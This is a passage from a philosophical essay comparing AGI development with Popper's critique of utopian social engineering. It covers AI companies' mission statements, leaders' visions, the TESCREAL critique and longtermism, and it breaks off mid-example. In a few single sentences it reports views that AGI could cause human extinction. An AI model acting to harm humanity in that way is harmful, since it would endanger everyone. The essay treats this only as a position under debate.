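# Is building artificial general intelligence a utopian project in Popper's sense?

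## What did Popper warn against?

The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) distinguished two ways of reforming a society. In piecemeal engineering, which he favoured, reformers take one identified evil at a time, try a remedy and correct it in light of the results. In utopian engineering, which he also called holistic engineering, they remake society as a whole according to a plan. Popper thought that nobody could carry out such a plan rationally and that attempts to do so tended towards tyranny. Several AI companies, including OpenAI, say they are building artificial general intelligence for the benefit of all humanity. Is this the kind of project Popper warned against?

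Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Some definitions measure economic output, and others measure the range of skills. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Popper wrote about governments and revolutionary movements, and most critics of AGI today do not cite him, so any comparison has to begin with what he argued and why.

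### The argument against utopian engineering

Popper developed the argument while teaching in New Zealand during the Second World War, and he called the resulting books his "war effort". Most of it is already in his 1940 lecture *Ideal and Reality in Society*, and many of the lecture's sentences recur in chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Sections 20 to 24 of *The Poverty of Historicism*, published first as journal articles and then as a book in 1957, add an account of social experiments. *Utopia and Violence*, a talk he gave in Brussels in 1947, explains why disputes about ideals turn violent.

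Popper begins with the argument for utopianism, which he considers dangerous because it is attractive. According to this argument, acting rationally means choosing suitable means to an end. A rational reformer must therefore settle the ultimate end first, because intermediate aims are only means and may lead the wrong way. In politics, the ultimate end is the ideal society. It seems to follow that nobody can act rationally in politics without a blueprint, a description of the final state of society that the planner fixes in advance and uses to choose every step towards it.

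Popper accepts that an action is rational only in relation to some aim, but he denies that the aim must be a final state of history. Relieving present suffering is also an aim, and a reformer doesn't need a picture of a perfect society to judge how well a hospital or a tax serves it. The rest of his argument concerns what happens to planners who insist on a blueprint for one anyway.

The first difficulty for utopian planners is ignorance. Factual knowledge comes from experience, and nobody has enough experience of rebuilding whole societies to predict the results. In the lecture, Popper says that the sociology needed for engineering on this scale does not exist "at present", a qualification his critics later seized on. *The Poverty of Historicism* argues that more research would not solve the problem, because the relevant knowledge is scattered across many individual minds, and a planner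 can centralise power but not that knowledge. Planners cannot find out what millions of people want, so they use education and propaganda to make people more alike, which destroys the evidence they would need to plan wisely.

People also staff the institutions that planners design, and they behave in ways no design can determine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought this "human factor" would push utopian engineers into trying to change human nature, moulding people to fit the new society instead of building a society fit for people. Popper adds that the plan then can't be tested, because planners can dismiss anyone who dislikes living in the new society as not yet ready for it.

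Even a well-informed planner will make mistakes, and Popper's political answer to this draws on his theory of science. Scientists make progress by finding out which of their conjectures fail. Similarly, the piecemeal engineer compares the result he expected with the result he got, and he avoids reforms so large and complicated that he couldn't tell which cause had which effect.

Popper gives no figures for this, but a small example of ours shows the size of the difficulty. Suppose a government adopts ten reforms on the same day. Ten yes-or-no choices allow 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations, and the government has seen the outcome of one. If unemployment then rises, the cause may be any one of the reforms, two that work badly together, or a foreign recession. A government that introduces the reforms one by one, and waits each time, gets ten comparisons and can drop the reform after which things got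 worse. Statisticians can test many changes together, but they need many separate trials with different combinations, and a society that changes all at once provides only one. Going one by one can also mislead, because a reform that does harm alone but good in combination with another will look like a failure, and the government will abandon it.

Popper denies that a social experiment must remake a whole structure, whether a village's or a nation's, to be realistic. He considers the utopian objection that if we lack experience of large-scale planning, we should get it by trying, because an experiment in socialism confined to one village would teach us nothing about a modern economy. He agrees about the village, but argues that a new kind of life insurance, a new tax or a change in the penal code is also an experiment, carried out under real conditions in ordinary society. Opening a shop is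 a smaller experiment of the same kind. He makes a similar point about machines. No manufacturer would put a new engine into production from a drawing alone, and engineers can plan an entire factory on paper because they and their predecessors have already made the relevant mistakes on earlier machines, one part at a time.

Popper argued that, in practice, planners run into surprises and hurriedly patch their grand plan. He called this "unplanned planning". One of his examples is Lenin, whose government suppressed most private trade after the revolution of 1917 and let markets back in from 1921. Haworth sums up the point in *‘The Open Society’ Revisited* by saying that whoever tries holistic engineering ends up doing piecemeal engineering badly.

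Rebuilding a society also disrupts many lives for a long time, so people will complain from the start, and a planner who stopped for each complaint would never finish. Popper concludes that utopian engineers must ignore many complaints, will come to see suppressing unreasonable objections as part of their job, and will end up suppressing reasonable ones too. But a government relies on complaints to learn that a measure has gone wrong. Even a benevolent dictator has trouble finding out whether a policy is having its intended effects, because people under authoritarian rule are slow to report bad news. A plan for the whole of society also requires strong central rule by a few people. In the lecture, Popper calls dictatorship a likely rather than a certain result.

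Building a new society would take generations, which makes matters worse. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, a chapter of the LSE Press book *The Open Society as an Enemy*, illustrates the timescale with London's Elizabeth line, a 42-kilometre railway. Planners first proposed the ideas behind it in 1919, and it opened in 2022. In the meantime, the original planners of a new society die or lose office, and ideas about what is desirable change, especially during the upheaval the plan itself causes. Each time the goal changes, steps already taken may turn out to lead away from the new one, so people may make heavy sacrifices without reaching any goal. And if the ideal is very distant, nobody can say with confidence whether a given step led towards it.

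Popper says the planners could keep their goal fixed only if there were one unchanging ideal and rational methods for establishing what it is and how to reach it. He thinks no such methods exist. A physicist cannot learn from physics whether to build a plough or an atomic bomb, and social scientists cannot use their science to choose between ideal societies either. People can argue about ends, and Popper spends much of the Brussels talk doing so, but argument cannot compel agreement on them. Disagreements about the ideal society therefore become somewhat like religious ones. Since the plan makes sense only if its aim stays constant for decades, a rival ideal threatens it, and the planners must convert their rivals or crush them, with propaganda and censorship serving the same purpose.

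This last step, from disagreement to force, describes a tendency, and Popper gives less historical evidence for it than one might expect. He mostly criticizes "typical" planners rather than named governments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that while writing these books he counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, which seems odd in hindsight. The steps about knowledge and error need less historical support because they follow from what it takes to learn from a trial.

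### What Popper recommended

Popper's alternative is to relieve suffering. Reformers should look for the most urgent evils in their society and attack them directly. In the Brussels talk he proposes fighting poverty with a guaranteed minimum income, and disease by building hospitals and medical schools. Such measures still need blueprints, but only for single institutions, such as health insurance or arbitration courts. If one goes wrong, the damage is limited and the repair fairly easy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pursuing one specific goal at a time lets reformers see unwanted side effects and adjust.

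The first of Popper's two reasons for fighting evils rather than pursuing ideals was moral. He thought we have a direct duty to help people who are suffering, but no comparable duty to make contented people happier. Governments should reduce misery and leave happiness to private effort. He concluded that nobody may treat one generation's misery as a means to a later generation's happiness, however great or widely shared that happiness would be. Our immediate duties, in his view, are to people now alive and to the next generation.

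The other reason is political. People who suffer from unemployment or war can say so themselves, and those better off can hardly claim that they would be glad to change places. But an ideal society exists only in descriptions, and few people, if any, could judge whether a description on that scale would work or what suffering it might involve. A reformer who points to an evil therefore has a better chance of persuading a majority and proceeding by democratic means than one who preaches an ideal. Popper's claim is only comparative, and it has exceptions. People who agree that hunger is an evil may quarrel for years over whether inequality is one.

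Popper allowed both ideals and large reforms, though readers often think he forbade them. The piecemeal politician of the 1940 lecture "may or may not have a blueprint of society before his mind", and may hope that mankind will one day reach an ideal state. But he will not let a distant ideal override the claims of people alive now. Popper also did not reject ideals as unattainable. He noted that states had suppressed private violence within their borders, though many had called that impossible, and he saw no reason why an international police force could not do the same for aggression between states.

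A large reform can be piecemeal in Popper's sense if the reformers test it in stages and would cut it short if the results were bad. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper says he has set no limit to the scope of a piecemeal approach. He includes constitutional reform, and says that a series of reforms with one general tendency, such as more equal incomes, might in time alter the class structure. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) highlights the passage where Popper explains how the piecemeal engineer differs from the holist. The piecemeal engineer keeps an open mind about how far the reform should go, while the holist "has decided beforehand" that a complete reconstruction is possible and necessary. Scale still matters indirectly, because the larger a change is, the harder it is to trace what went wrong.

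### Four marks of a utopian project

Popper never drew up a checklist. The following four marks are our summary of what makes a project utopian for him.

1. A blueprint. The planners fix a description of the final state of society in advance and choose each step by reference to it.
2. Whole-society scope. The plan covers society as a whole, where a piecemeal reform would take a single institution or a single evil.
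3. Errors that nobody can trace or undo. So much changes together that bad results do not point to their causes, or the changes have gone too far for anyone to reverse them.
4. Rule by a few. A small group holds the power to carry the plan through and is in a position to disregard the people who object.

In Popper's account, a blueprint for the whole of society leads to untraceable errors and concentrated power. But the car transformed entire societies without anyone planning the result, and some of its effects, such as those on the layout of cities, have been very hard to reverse. Such a change fits Popper's category of utopian projects poorly because it has their scope and some of their irreversibility but no plan.

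In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper says that utopian engineering is always public and never private, because he has in mind planners who extend the power of the state until it covers nearly everything. Taken as a definition, this would exclude every private firm. But his reasons for warning against utopian engineering support a looser reading. A private planner would face the same ignorance of consequences and the same untraceable errors as a government minister. Popper's argument about silencing complaints applies less easily to firms, which have no police, although they may have other ways of ignoring people.

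Historicism, Popper's name for the belief that history follows laws or a destiny that lets us foresee its course, is separate from utopianism but often accompanies it. Popper admitted that this was a strange alliance, because planning is pointless if history will take its course regardless. Marx, whom Popper treats as the leading modern historicist, mocked people who designed socialist societies on paper. Yet historicists and utopian engineers both think in terms of society as a whole, and both tend to look forward to a final state in which its conflicts end. Someone who believes he knows where history is going is easily tempted to hurry it along, or, in Marx's phrase, to lessen its "birth pangs", and may come to see the suffering on the way as unavoidable.

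Historicism is not one of the four marks because a person can be a historicist without planning anything, or plan from a blueprint without believing that history is heading toward his goal. Plato, as Popper reads him, thought that history naturally tended toward decay and designed his ideal state to stop it. Popper's chief argument against historicism is that the future depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict. Most of his arguments against blueprints are separate from this one.

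### Objections to the distinction

Popper models political reform on scientific testing, and Haworth doubts that the two are alike enough. Scientists eventually test rival theories against the same observations and experiments. Politics has no single decisive standard, so a reform that lowers unemployment and raises prices will count as a success for some voters and a failure for others. A Popperian can answer that piecemeal reform doesn't need a decisive test, only people who can say whether the evil in question has shrunk and some means of removing a government that ignores them. That reply works well for narrow aims, such as fewer deaths from cholera, but less well for broader ones, which Popper could count as another reason to keep aims narrow.

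A more damaging objection is that the line between the two methods is blurred. Cornelissen points to Popper's own hedges, that the knowledge for large-scale engineering does not exist "at present" and that a complete reconstruction would not work "at once". Experience might therefore one day justify planning on the largest scale, and the difference between good reform and utopian folly would then depend only on whether the experiment succeeded, not on any principle. Popper answers by contrasting an open mind with a decision made beforehand, which makes the distinction depend on the reformer's attitude rather than the size of the reform. Cornelissen objects that preferring the scientific attitude is itself a value judgement, and that Popper cannot show it to be rational because he separates facts from decisions so strictly.

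Popper conceded part of this in Brussels, where he said that his rationalism rested on "an irrational faith in the attitude of reasonableness". The distinction is still largely as useful in practice. One can ask planners which results would make them shrink or drop the plan, and who has the power to hold them to that. Planners who can't name any such result have decided beforehand, even if they say they have open minds. The answers will differ by degree, so some projects will fall between the two methods, and anyone arguing that a project is utopian has to show how utopian it is.

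Alexander accuses Popper of offering a false choice in *The Open Society* between piecemeal reform and a complete reconstruction of the social world. Many problems are connected, so solving one makes others better or worse, and a sensible reformer would consider them together. Alexander calls this "multifaceted social engineering" and cites Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the social reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after 1945. Both governments had wide public support and a vision of the society they wanted, but neither planned every detail or tried to rebuild everything at once.

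The case rests on the fitness landscape, an idea from evolutionary biology that Sewall Wright proposed in 1932. Each possible combination of policies is a point on a map, and the height of the ground shows how well a society with those policies does. Small improvements move a society uphill until every nearby step leads down. This point is a local optimum, and it may be far lower than a peak across a valley. Alexander argues that piecemeal reform usually gets stuck at such points. A multifaceted reformer changes several policies together, accepting that things may get worse for a time in order to have a better chance of reaching the higher peak. The example of the ten reforms shows the same problem, since one of them does harm on its own but good when combined with others.

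Alexander still does not defend utopian engineering. In the same chapter, he agrees with Popper that planners cannot obtain the knowledge for total reconstruction, but he finds Popper's reason faulty. He objects that if knowledge comes from experience, a lack of experience shows only that nobody has tried. He prefers to argue from the Soviet planners, who did try. They set quotas for coffins from forecasts of deaths, and if the plan called for 1,000 and only 800 people died, the workshops still had to make the other 200. Because officials judged success by the quantity of raw materials used, sofas grew larger and chandeliers grew so heavy that they were in danger of pulling out of the ceiling.

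A Popperian can reply that the picture of the valley shows the whole landscape from above, a view no reformer has. Governments know the ground near them and have reports from other countries and other times. To cross the valley, they would have to impose definite losses on living people for a peak whose height and position they are guessing, which is close to the sacrifice Popper ruled out. He did allow coordinated change. *The Poverty of Historicism* leaves room for a series of reforms with a common direction, and Alexander grants that a generous reading of piecemeal engineering covers adjusting several policies together, so long as each adjustment is modest and brings a net improvement. The remaining disagreement is over whether a government may knowingly make things worse for a while. Alexander is right that Popper's caution on this point will keep some good arrangements out of reach.

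Alexander's historical examples are less of a problem for Popper's view than they seem. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, a central part of the New Deal, and Roosevelt went on to other measures. British voters removed Attlee's government in 1951, and its successors returned the steel industry to private owners but kept the National Health Service. Both programmes were broad, but courts or voters could remove the parts they judged to have failed and keep the rest.

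Marxists make a related, stronger objection. If the structure of an economy causes poverty and unemployment, treating them one at a time will leave the cause in place. An essay on Popper in Partisan Review (1959) traced his rejection of holistic change to his claim that no one can coherently study or plan "the whole of society", and held that escaping barbarism might still require structural change. Popper's best answer is that people can know a problem is systemic without knowing which system would be free of it. The builders of a new structure would lack experience of it and make many mistakes. They would have to correct these one by one, which is the piecemeal work they had hoped to skip, and they would have to do it after the old institutions had been destroyed. If two institutions jointly produce an evil, a piecemeal reformer can change both, starting in one region if possible.

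The answer is weakest for evils that no partial measure reduces. In an arms race, one country's restraint may achieve nothing. In the Brussels talk, Popper gives arms races as an example of the intolerable strain that can build up when a dispute stays unsettled and the parties keep preparing to decide it. For conflict between states in general, he wanted international courts and an international police force, a very large reform aimed at a single evil.

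## Do the companies' missions amount to a blueprint for society?

A company's mission can resemble one of Popper's blueprints without being one. "A cure for cancer" is a result and "a machine that can do most jobs" is a capability, but neither specifies who will own the hospitals or how people without jobs will live. A document contains a blueprint only if it describes how society will be arranged in the end, presents that description as settled, and bases its recommendations for the present on it.

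### What the developers say they are building

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its Charter in 2018 and still had it online in 2026. Its stated mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI says it will try to build AGI itself, but would count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped someone else build it. It also promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and help it if that rival comes close to building AGI first. The Charter does not describe how people would live or govern themselves once AGI exists.

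OpenAI's nonprofit also has to state its mission each year in its US tax return. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 and found these changes:

| Tax year | Change in the stated mission |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 | Original text: advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, help the world build safe AI, and share plans openly |
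| 2018 | Drops the lines about working within a larger community and sharing plans |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | "General-purpose artificial intelligence" replaces "digital intelligence"; OpenAI will now develop and deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022 | Adds that the AI should "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | Cuts the text to one sentence, that AGI should benefit "all of humanity", with no mention of safety or of freedom from the need for profit |

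Willison highlights the removal of any reference to safety, but another deletion matters more to whether the mission is a blueprint. The 2016 text included the aim of spreading AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible, which at least bears on how a future society would distribute goods. By 2024 the tax return no longer included that aim, though the Charter still has a section on broadly distributed benefits.

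The definition of AGI has also shifted. In 2024, OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", a definition based on ability that doesn't mention the economy. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 overview by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists several other definitions, including one, reportedly from OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, that depends on $100 billion in profits.

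OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the mission in April 2026 in *Our principles*. He hopes for a future of "widespread flourishing" at a level that is hard to imagine today, in which everyone can have "an excellent life". He uses the term AGI only twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter, and Euronews (2026) also reported that OpenAI was giving the term less emphasis. In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out three current goals in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They want to build an AI system that can increasingly do AI research, to speed up economic growth while sharing the gains widely, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" to use as they choose. They reject automating everything, which they think would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

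Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to *Anthropic's public benefit mission* (2026), a summary of the company's filings in Delaware, the 2021 version included the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement". In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic takes on the task of "safely guiding the world through a technological revolution" but also calls itself just one piece of an evolving puzzle.

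Google DeepMind described its mission as to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" in *Finding humour in AI*, a 2025 page. On its about page in November 2026, it wrote that AGI could drive one of the greatest transformations in history and that the company was working to ensure AI benefits everyone.

Meta and Microsoft prefer the word "superintelligence". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would build "personal superintelligence" to help each user pursue their own goals. By contrast, he wrote, others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a dole. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft proposed a "humanist superintelligence", very capable systems that people keep within limits and apply to particular problems such as medical diagnosis and clean energy.

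### Two fuller pictures of the future

Mission statements are short, and a company's leaders could set out a blueprint elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much fuller picture, in five parts, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He writes of "powerful AI" rather than AGI because, according to *agi (disambiguation)*, a jasmi.news essay on the term's history, he finds "AGI" too "religious" and "sci-fi". He imagines millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he described the earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that had dealt with AI's risks and used the technology to raise everyone's quality of life.

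In biology, Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and prevent Alzheimer's disease, and people might live twice as long. Most of these are targets of the kind Popper favoured. Each names an evil that sufferers can point to, and anyone can check later whether it has shrunk. (Whether a general AI is the best way to reach them is a separate matter.)

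On neuroscience, he also starts with cures, for depression, schizophrenia and addiction, but then proposes improving the everyday experience of people who aren't ill. Here he crosses Popper's line between relieving misery and increasing happiness.

Amodei is less confident about economic development, because corruption and weak institutions can block progress that technology makes possible. He hopes that poor countries will get the new medicines quickly and that their economies might grow by as much as 20% a year. These are targets for health and income, and he doesn't say what kind of economy should produce them.

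Amodei's most political proposals concern peace and government. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, so he proposes that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI and use it to gain military superiority. The coalition would offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support, until its adversaries found it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. This is a plan for how power should be distributed among states. Unlike Popper's international police, which would have acted for all states, the coalition would act for one side.

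Amodei proposes the least about work and meaning. He thinks people will keep useful economic roles for a while, but that in the long run the present economic system may no longer make sense. He mentions a universal basic income as perhaps a small part of the answer and admits he doesn't know the rest. A blueprint would have to settle how most people would make a living, which he leaves open. He also warns against AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation.

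Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wants far more energy for everyone and thinks the Earth could support 50 billion people. Yet he denies being a utopian and cites an argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek, close to Popper's own, that central planners can never gather the knowledge they need. Andreessen leaves the shape of society to markets, so he has no blueprint for it. He is much less flexible about the method. He holds that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, which he compares to murder, so it is hard to see what evidence could persuade him to slow down. In that respect he resembles Popper's holist, who has made up his mind beforehand.

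### The case that there is a blueprint

A company that promises to benefit all of humanity needs some view of what is good for everyone, including people who never use its products. The promise also concerns an outcome. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once said that the true mission was for AGI to go well for humanity, not for OpenAI to build it. Campaigners who want OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control of the company quote the remark in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* to show that building AGI is only a means. If they are right, OpenAI is trying to bring about a certain state of the world, not just making a tool and leaving the consequences to others.

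The Charter's definition of AGI strengthens the case that the missions amount to a blueprint, because it describes a machine by its role in the economy. Most households live on wages, and governments raise much of their revenue by taxing those wages. If employers adopted machines that outperformed people at most paid work, those arrangements could hardly stay the same. The definition would therefore already imply something about the society that has AGI.

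Altman also uses a belief in "a future of universal prosperity" to justify buying huge amounts of computing power while OpenAI's revenue is relatively small, and pushing to build data centres around the world. He can imagine giving up some of OpenAI's other aims for a time, such as letting users do as much as possible, but he is quite confident that prosperity will remain important. A distant good that stays fixed and justifies heavy spending today is close to what Popper described.

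This picture does not specify how society would be arranged. A social democrat and a libertarian could both want everyone to have an excellent life and still disagree about taxes, schools and who should own the data centres. Altman's goal gives OpenAI a reason to build computing capacity but no reason to prefer either one's policies. Likewise, the argument from the Charter's definition shows that AGI might force societies to find a new way of distributing income, but not that OpenAI has picked one.

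The missions do depart from Popper's advice in another respect, since he told reformers to fight concrete evils and the benefit of humanity is an abstract good. The OpenAI Foundation has the same mission but comes closer to that advice, with an initial commitment of $25 billion to two programmes, one for curing diseases and one for making society more resilient to AI's risks.

### The case that there is none

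When OpenAI proposes institutions, it proposes them individually. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports a stronger federal body for testing advanced AI models, and says it will work with policymakers on public wealth funds, tax changes, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. A legislature could adopt any one of these without the others, and OpenAI expects the list to change. Popper accepted blueprints for single institutions.

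The developers' visions are also hard to combine. Zuckerberg wants superintelligence in the hands of individuals, while Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to hold the lead. Altman and Pachocki call for an international organisation that could slow development when necessary, but Andreessen would say that such a slowdown causes deaths. The industry therefore has no common blueprint. Any single company could still be utopian in Popper's sense, because the utopians he criticised also disagreed with one another, and he thought their rivalry was part of what made them dangerous.

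A better argument is that the developers say they will change course. Altman makes adaptability one of OpenAI's five principles, and expects periods when the company will have to work with governments to solve serious safety or social problems before going further. In November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen if one didn't. OpenAI has named an outcome that would make it stop, which Popper's holist never does, but nobody outside the company could yet tell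 when that point had come.

The aim itself is too indefinite for anyone to work backwards from it to a plan for society. The essay on jasmi.news concludes that AGI is more a worldview than a technology, since nobody knows when developers will get there "or where 'there' is". None of the missions is a blueprint in Popper's sense, and neither is Andreessen's manifesto. Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies comes closest, but it covers relations between states and leaves open how people would live and work within them.

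### Transforming society without a plan

Even without a blueprint, the project is not piecemeal, because it starts from a capability that the developers expect to change almost everything, rather than from an identified evil as piecemeal reform does. Altman and Pachocki compare this capability to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where it first brought light and pumps and later many things that nobody had foreseen.

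Popper had no general objection to change of this kind. He thought that most institutions had grown up without anyone designing them, and that reformers should examine and repair what had grown. For example, most American farms still had no electricity in the mid-1930s, when Roosevelt's government began lending money to rural cooperatives to build power lines. The loans were a piecemeal remedy for a specific problem, and they didn't require anyone to have planned society's wider adoption of electricity.

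The comparison is imperfect because AI developers announce the transformation in advance and give it as a reason for building AGI. They intend to change all of society without specifying the result. Popper did not discuss this combination, so we need to check separately whether his objections to blueprints apply to it.

Popper's argument about violence mostly does not apply here, because it depended on planners having to protect one fixed goal from its rivals. A general capability can serve many goals, so changing one's mind about the ideal society need not waste the work already done. People may still fight over who controls the capability, which is a different conflict from the one Popper described.

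The objection to sacrifice still applies, because it covers any case in which someone imposes losses on people now for the sake of a later good, however sketchily they describe that good. Amodei's timetable of five to ten years weakens the objection, since many who bear the losses would live to see the benefits, though they might not share in them equally. For example, a translator who loses her livelihood to AI at fifty may never need the cancer drug that AI helped to discover.

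Popper's complaint that utopian plans can't be tested is stronger when there is no blueprint. Suppose that in fifteen years average incomes have doubled and doctors can cure most cancers, but a third of working-age adults cannot find paid work. A planner with a blueprint could at least compare this society with the planned one. OpenAI's mission doesn't specify whether this outcome would count as AGI benefiting all of humanity, so the company's leaders could call it a success or blame the unemployment on governments that adapted too slowly. They could make the mission testable by stating beforehand which results for work, income or health they would count as failure.

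## Do the ideas behind AGI make it a utopian project?

Some critics argue that the people who founded and funded the AI companies took the goal of AGI from older movements with openly utopian hopes. If so, the project might be utopian even though its official documents contain no blueprint, because a company can leave its leaders' beliefs out of its mission statement.

### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made the best-known case for this in the journal First Monday in 2024. They asked why so many people are trying to build AGI, and looked for an answer in the writings of the field's leading figures, in investigative journalism about its funding and in histories of eugenics. They traced the goal to seven overlapping movements, which they named TESCREAL after the initials. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*,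 an essay critical of the label, defines the seven roughly as follows:

| Movement | Central idea |
| --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely |
| Extropianism | Humanity should settle space and create, or become, new kinds of minds |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
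| Rationalism | A community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason and decide better |
| Effective altruism | A community that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Broken into steps, the argument is:

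1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism.
2. The other six movements are closely tied to transhumanism and share many of its members, so they have eugenic roots too.
3. The movements promise a utopia and warn of an apocalypse, and AGI could bring about either.
4. People with these beliefs have paid for much of the work on AGI and still drive the race to build it.
5. They want a machine that can do everything, so developers build systems with no defined purpose.
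6. Nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose. Developers should therefore build systems with limited, well-defined uses instead.

The argument combines claims about ancestry, influence and scope, and each could be true even if the other two were false. Gebru and Torres base their argument on the history of eugenics and on engineering practice, and we add the comparison with Popper.

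Transhumanism is linked to eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. In its digest of the article, the educational organisation Globaia dates the movement itself only to the late 1980s. Even a closer connection would prove little, because an idea's origin doesn't determine its merit. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also pioneered regression, a statistical method that economists still use.

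Gebru and Torres make a better version of the point when they argue that the old attitudes survive. They quote prejudiced remarks by leading figures and trace the movements' preoccupation with IQ back to the early eugenicists. Such attitudes would be a reason to distrust these figures' judgement of what benefits humanity. *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further, arguing that the "humanity" such utopias promise to liberate does not include Black and other marginalised people.

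Prejudice is a different fault from utopianism, though. Popper feared that planners would try to remake people to suit their plan, and remaking people is the transhumanists' original aim. But most of them want individuals to choose their own enhancements, and they have no planned society for the enhanced people to fit.

Gebru and Torres name Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen among the rich men who hold these beliefs or share their vision of the future. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres estimate that the billionaires on their list have given tens of billions of dollars to the movements. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres writes that the movement has had great influence in Silicon Valley since about 2015.

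Brennan replies that many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies. Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who builds AGI is a believer, so this does not refute their claim about founders and funders. Brennan's other objection, that the label groups rivals together, is stronger. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks delay kills people whom AI could have saved. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly warns that AGI's sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, two left-wing futurists who discussed the label on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), think it ignores the progressive wing of each philosophy.

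Yet Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that most people don't. Both think that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to shape the future and that our descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both look like believers in liberal democracy to a medieval peasant. These assumptions help to explain why people came to regard AGI as possible and important. They can't alone explain the race to build it, since Yudkowsky wants to halt AI development and Andreessen wants to speed it up. Profit now explains more of the race, because investors would still want machines that can do most paid work even if every believer left the industry.

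The thesis comes closest to Popper when it pairs utopia with apocalypse. *Whose Safety?* argues that fear of a catastrophe has made believers want to build AGI first rather than deterring them from building it. Someone who thinks that paradise or extinction depends on who builds it first has a powerful reason to override objections, and Torres asks what such a person would ever rule out. Brennan answers that Torres has found no extreme conduct, only things that all social movements do, such as raising money and advising governments. But that list describes campaigners and leaves out the companies, some of whose leaders say that the systems they are building could cause human extinction.

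The claim about scope does not depend on anyone's motives. A drug company tests a medicine against a named disease and knows before the trial what failure would look like. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design such tests for a system that is supposed to perform any task. Their objection resembles Popper's demand that a reformer compare the expected result with the actual one. A developer can reply that human beings are general too, and that society examines doctors on medicine and pilots on flying. Developers and regulators could likewise test a general system separately for each use. But a general system is available for thousands of untested uses on the day it is released.

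Brennan also argues that the charge of utopianism applies to Torres. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation and for ending economic growth, but has given few details about the society that would follow. If Brennan is right, Torres has a utopia too, but that neither strengthens nor weakens any of the three claims.

### Popper against longtermism

Longtermism is the part of TESCREAL that critics have attacked with Popper's arguments. Their usual target is "strong longtermism", which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended in a working paper. On this view, someone evaluating an action can often begin by ignoring its effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, because nearly everyone it could affect will live later.

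Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a donor with $10,000. They assume that a quadrillion (10¹⁵) people are still to come, and that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The billion dollars would then save 10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10¹⁰ lives on average, and the donor's share would save 100,000. The same $10,000 given to a malaria charity, at about $3,500 a life, would save about three.

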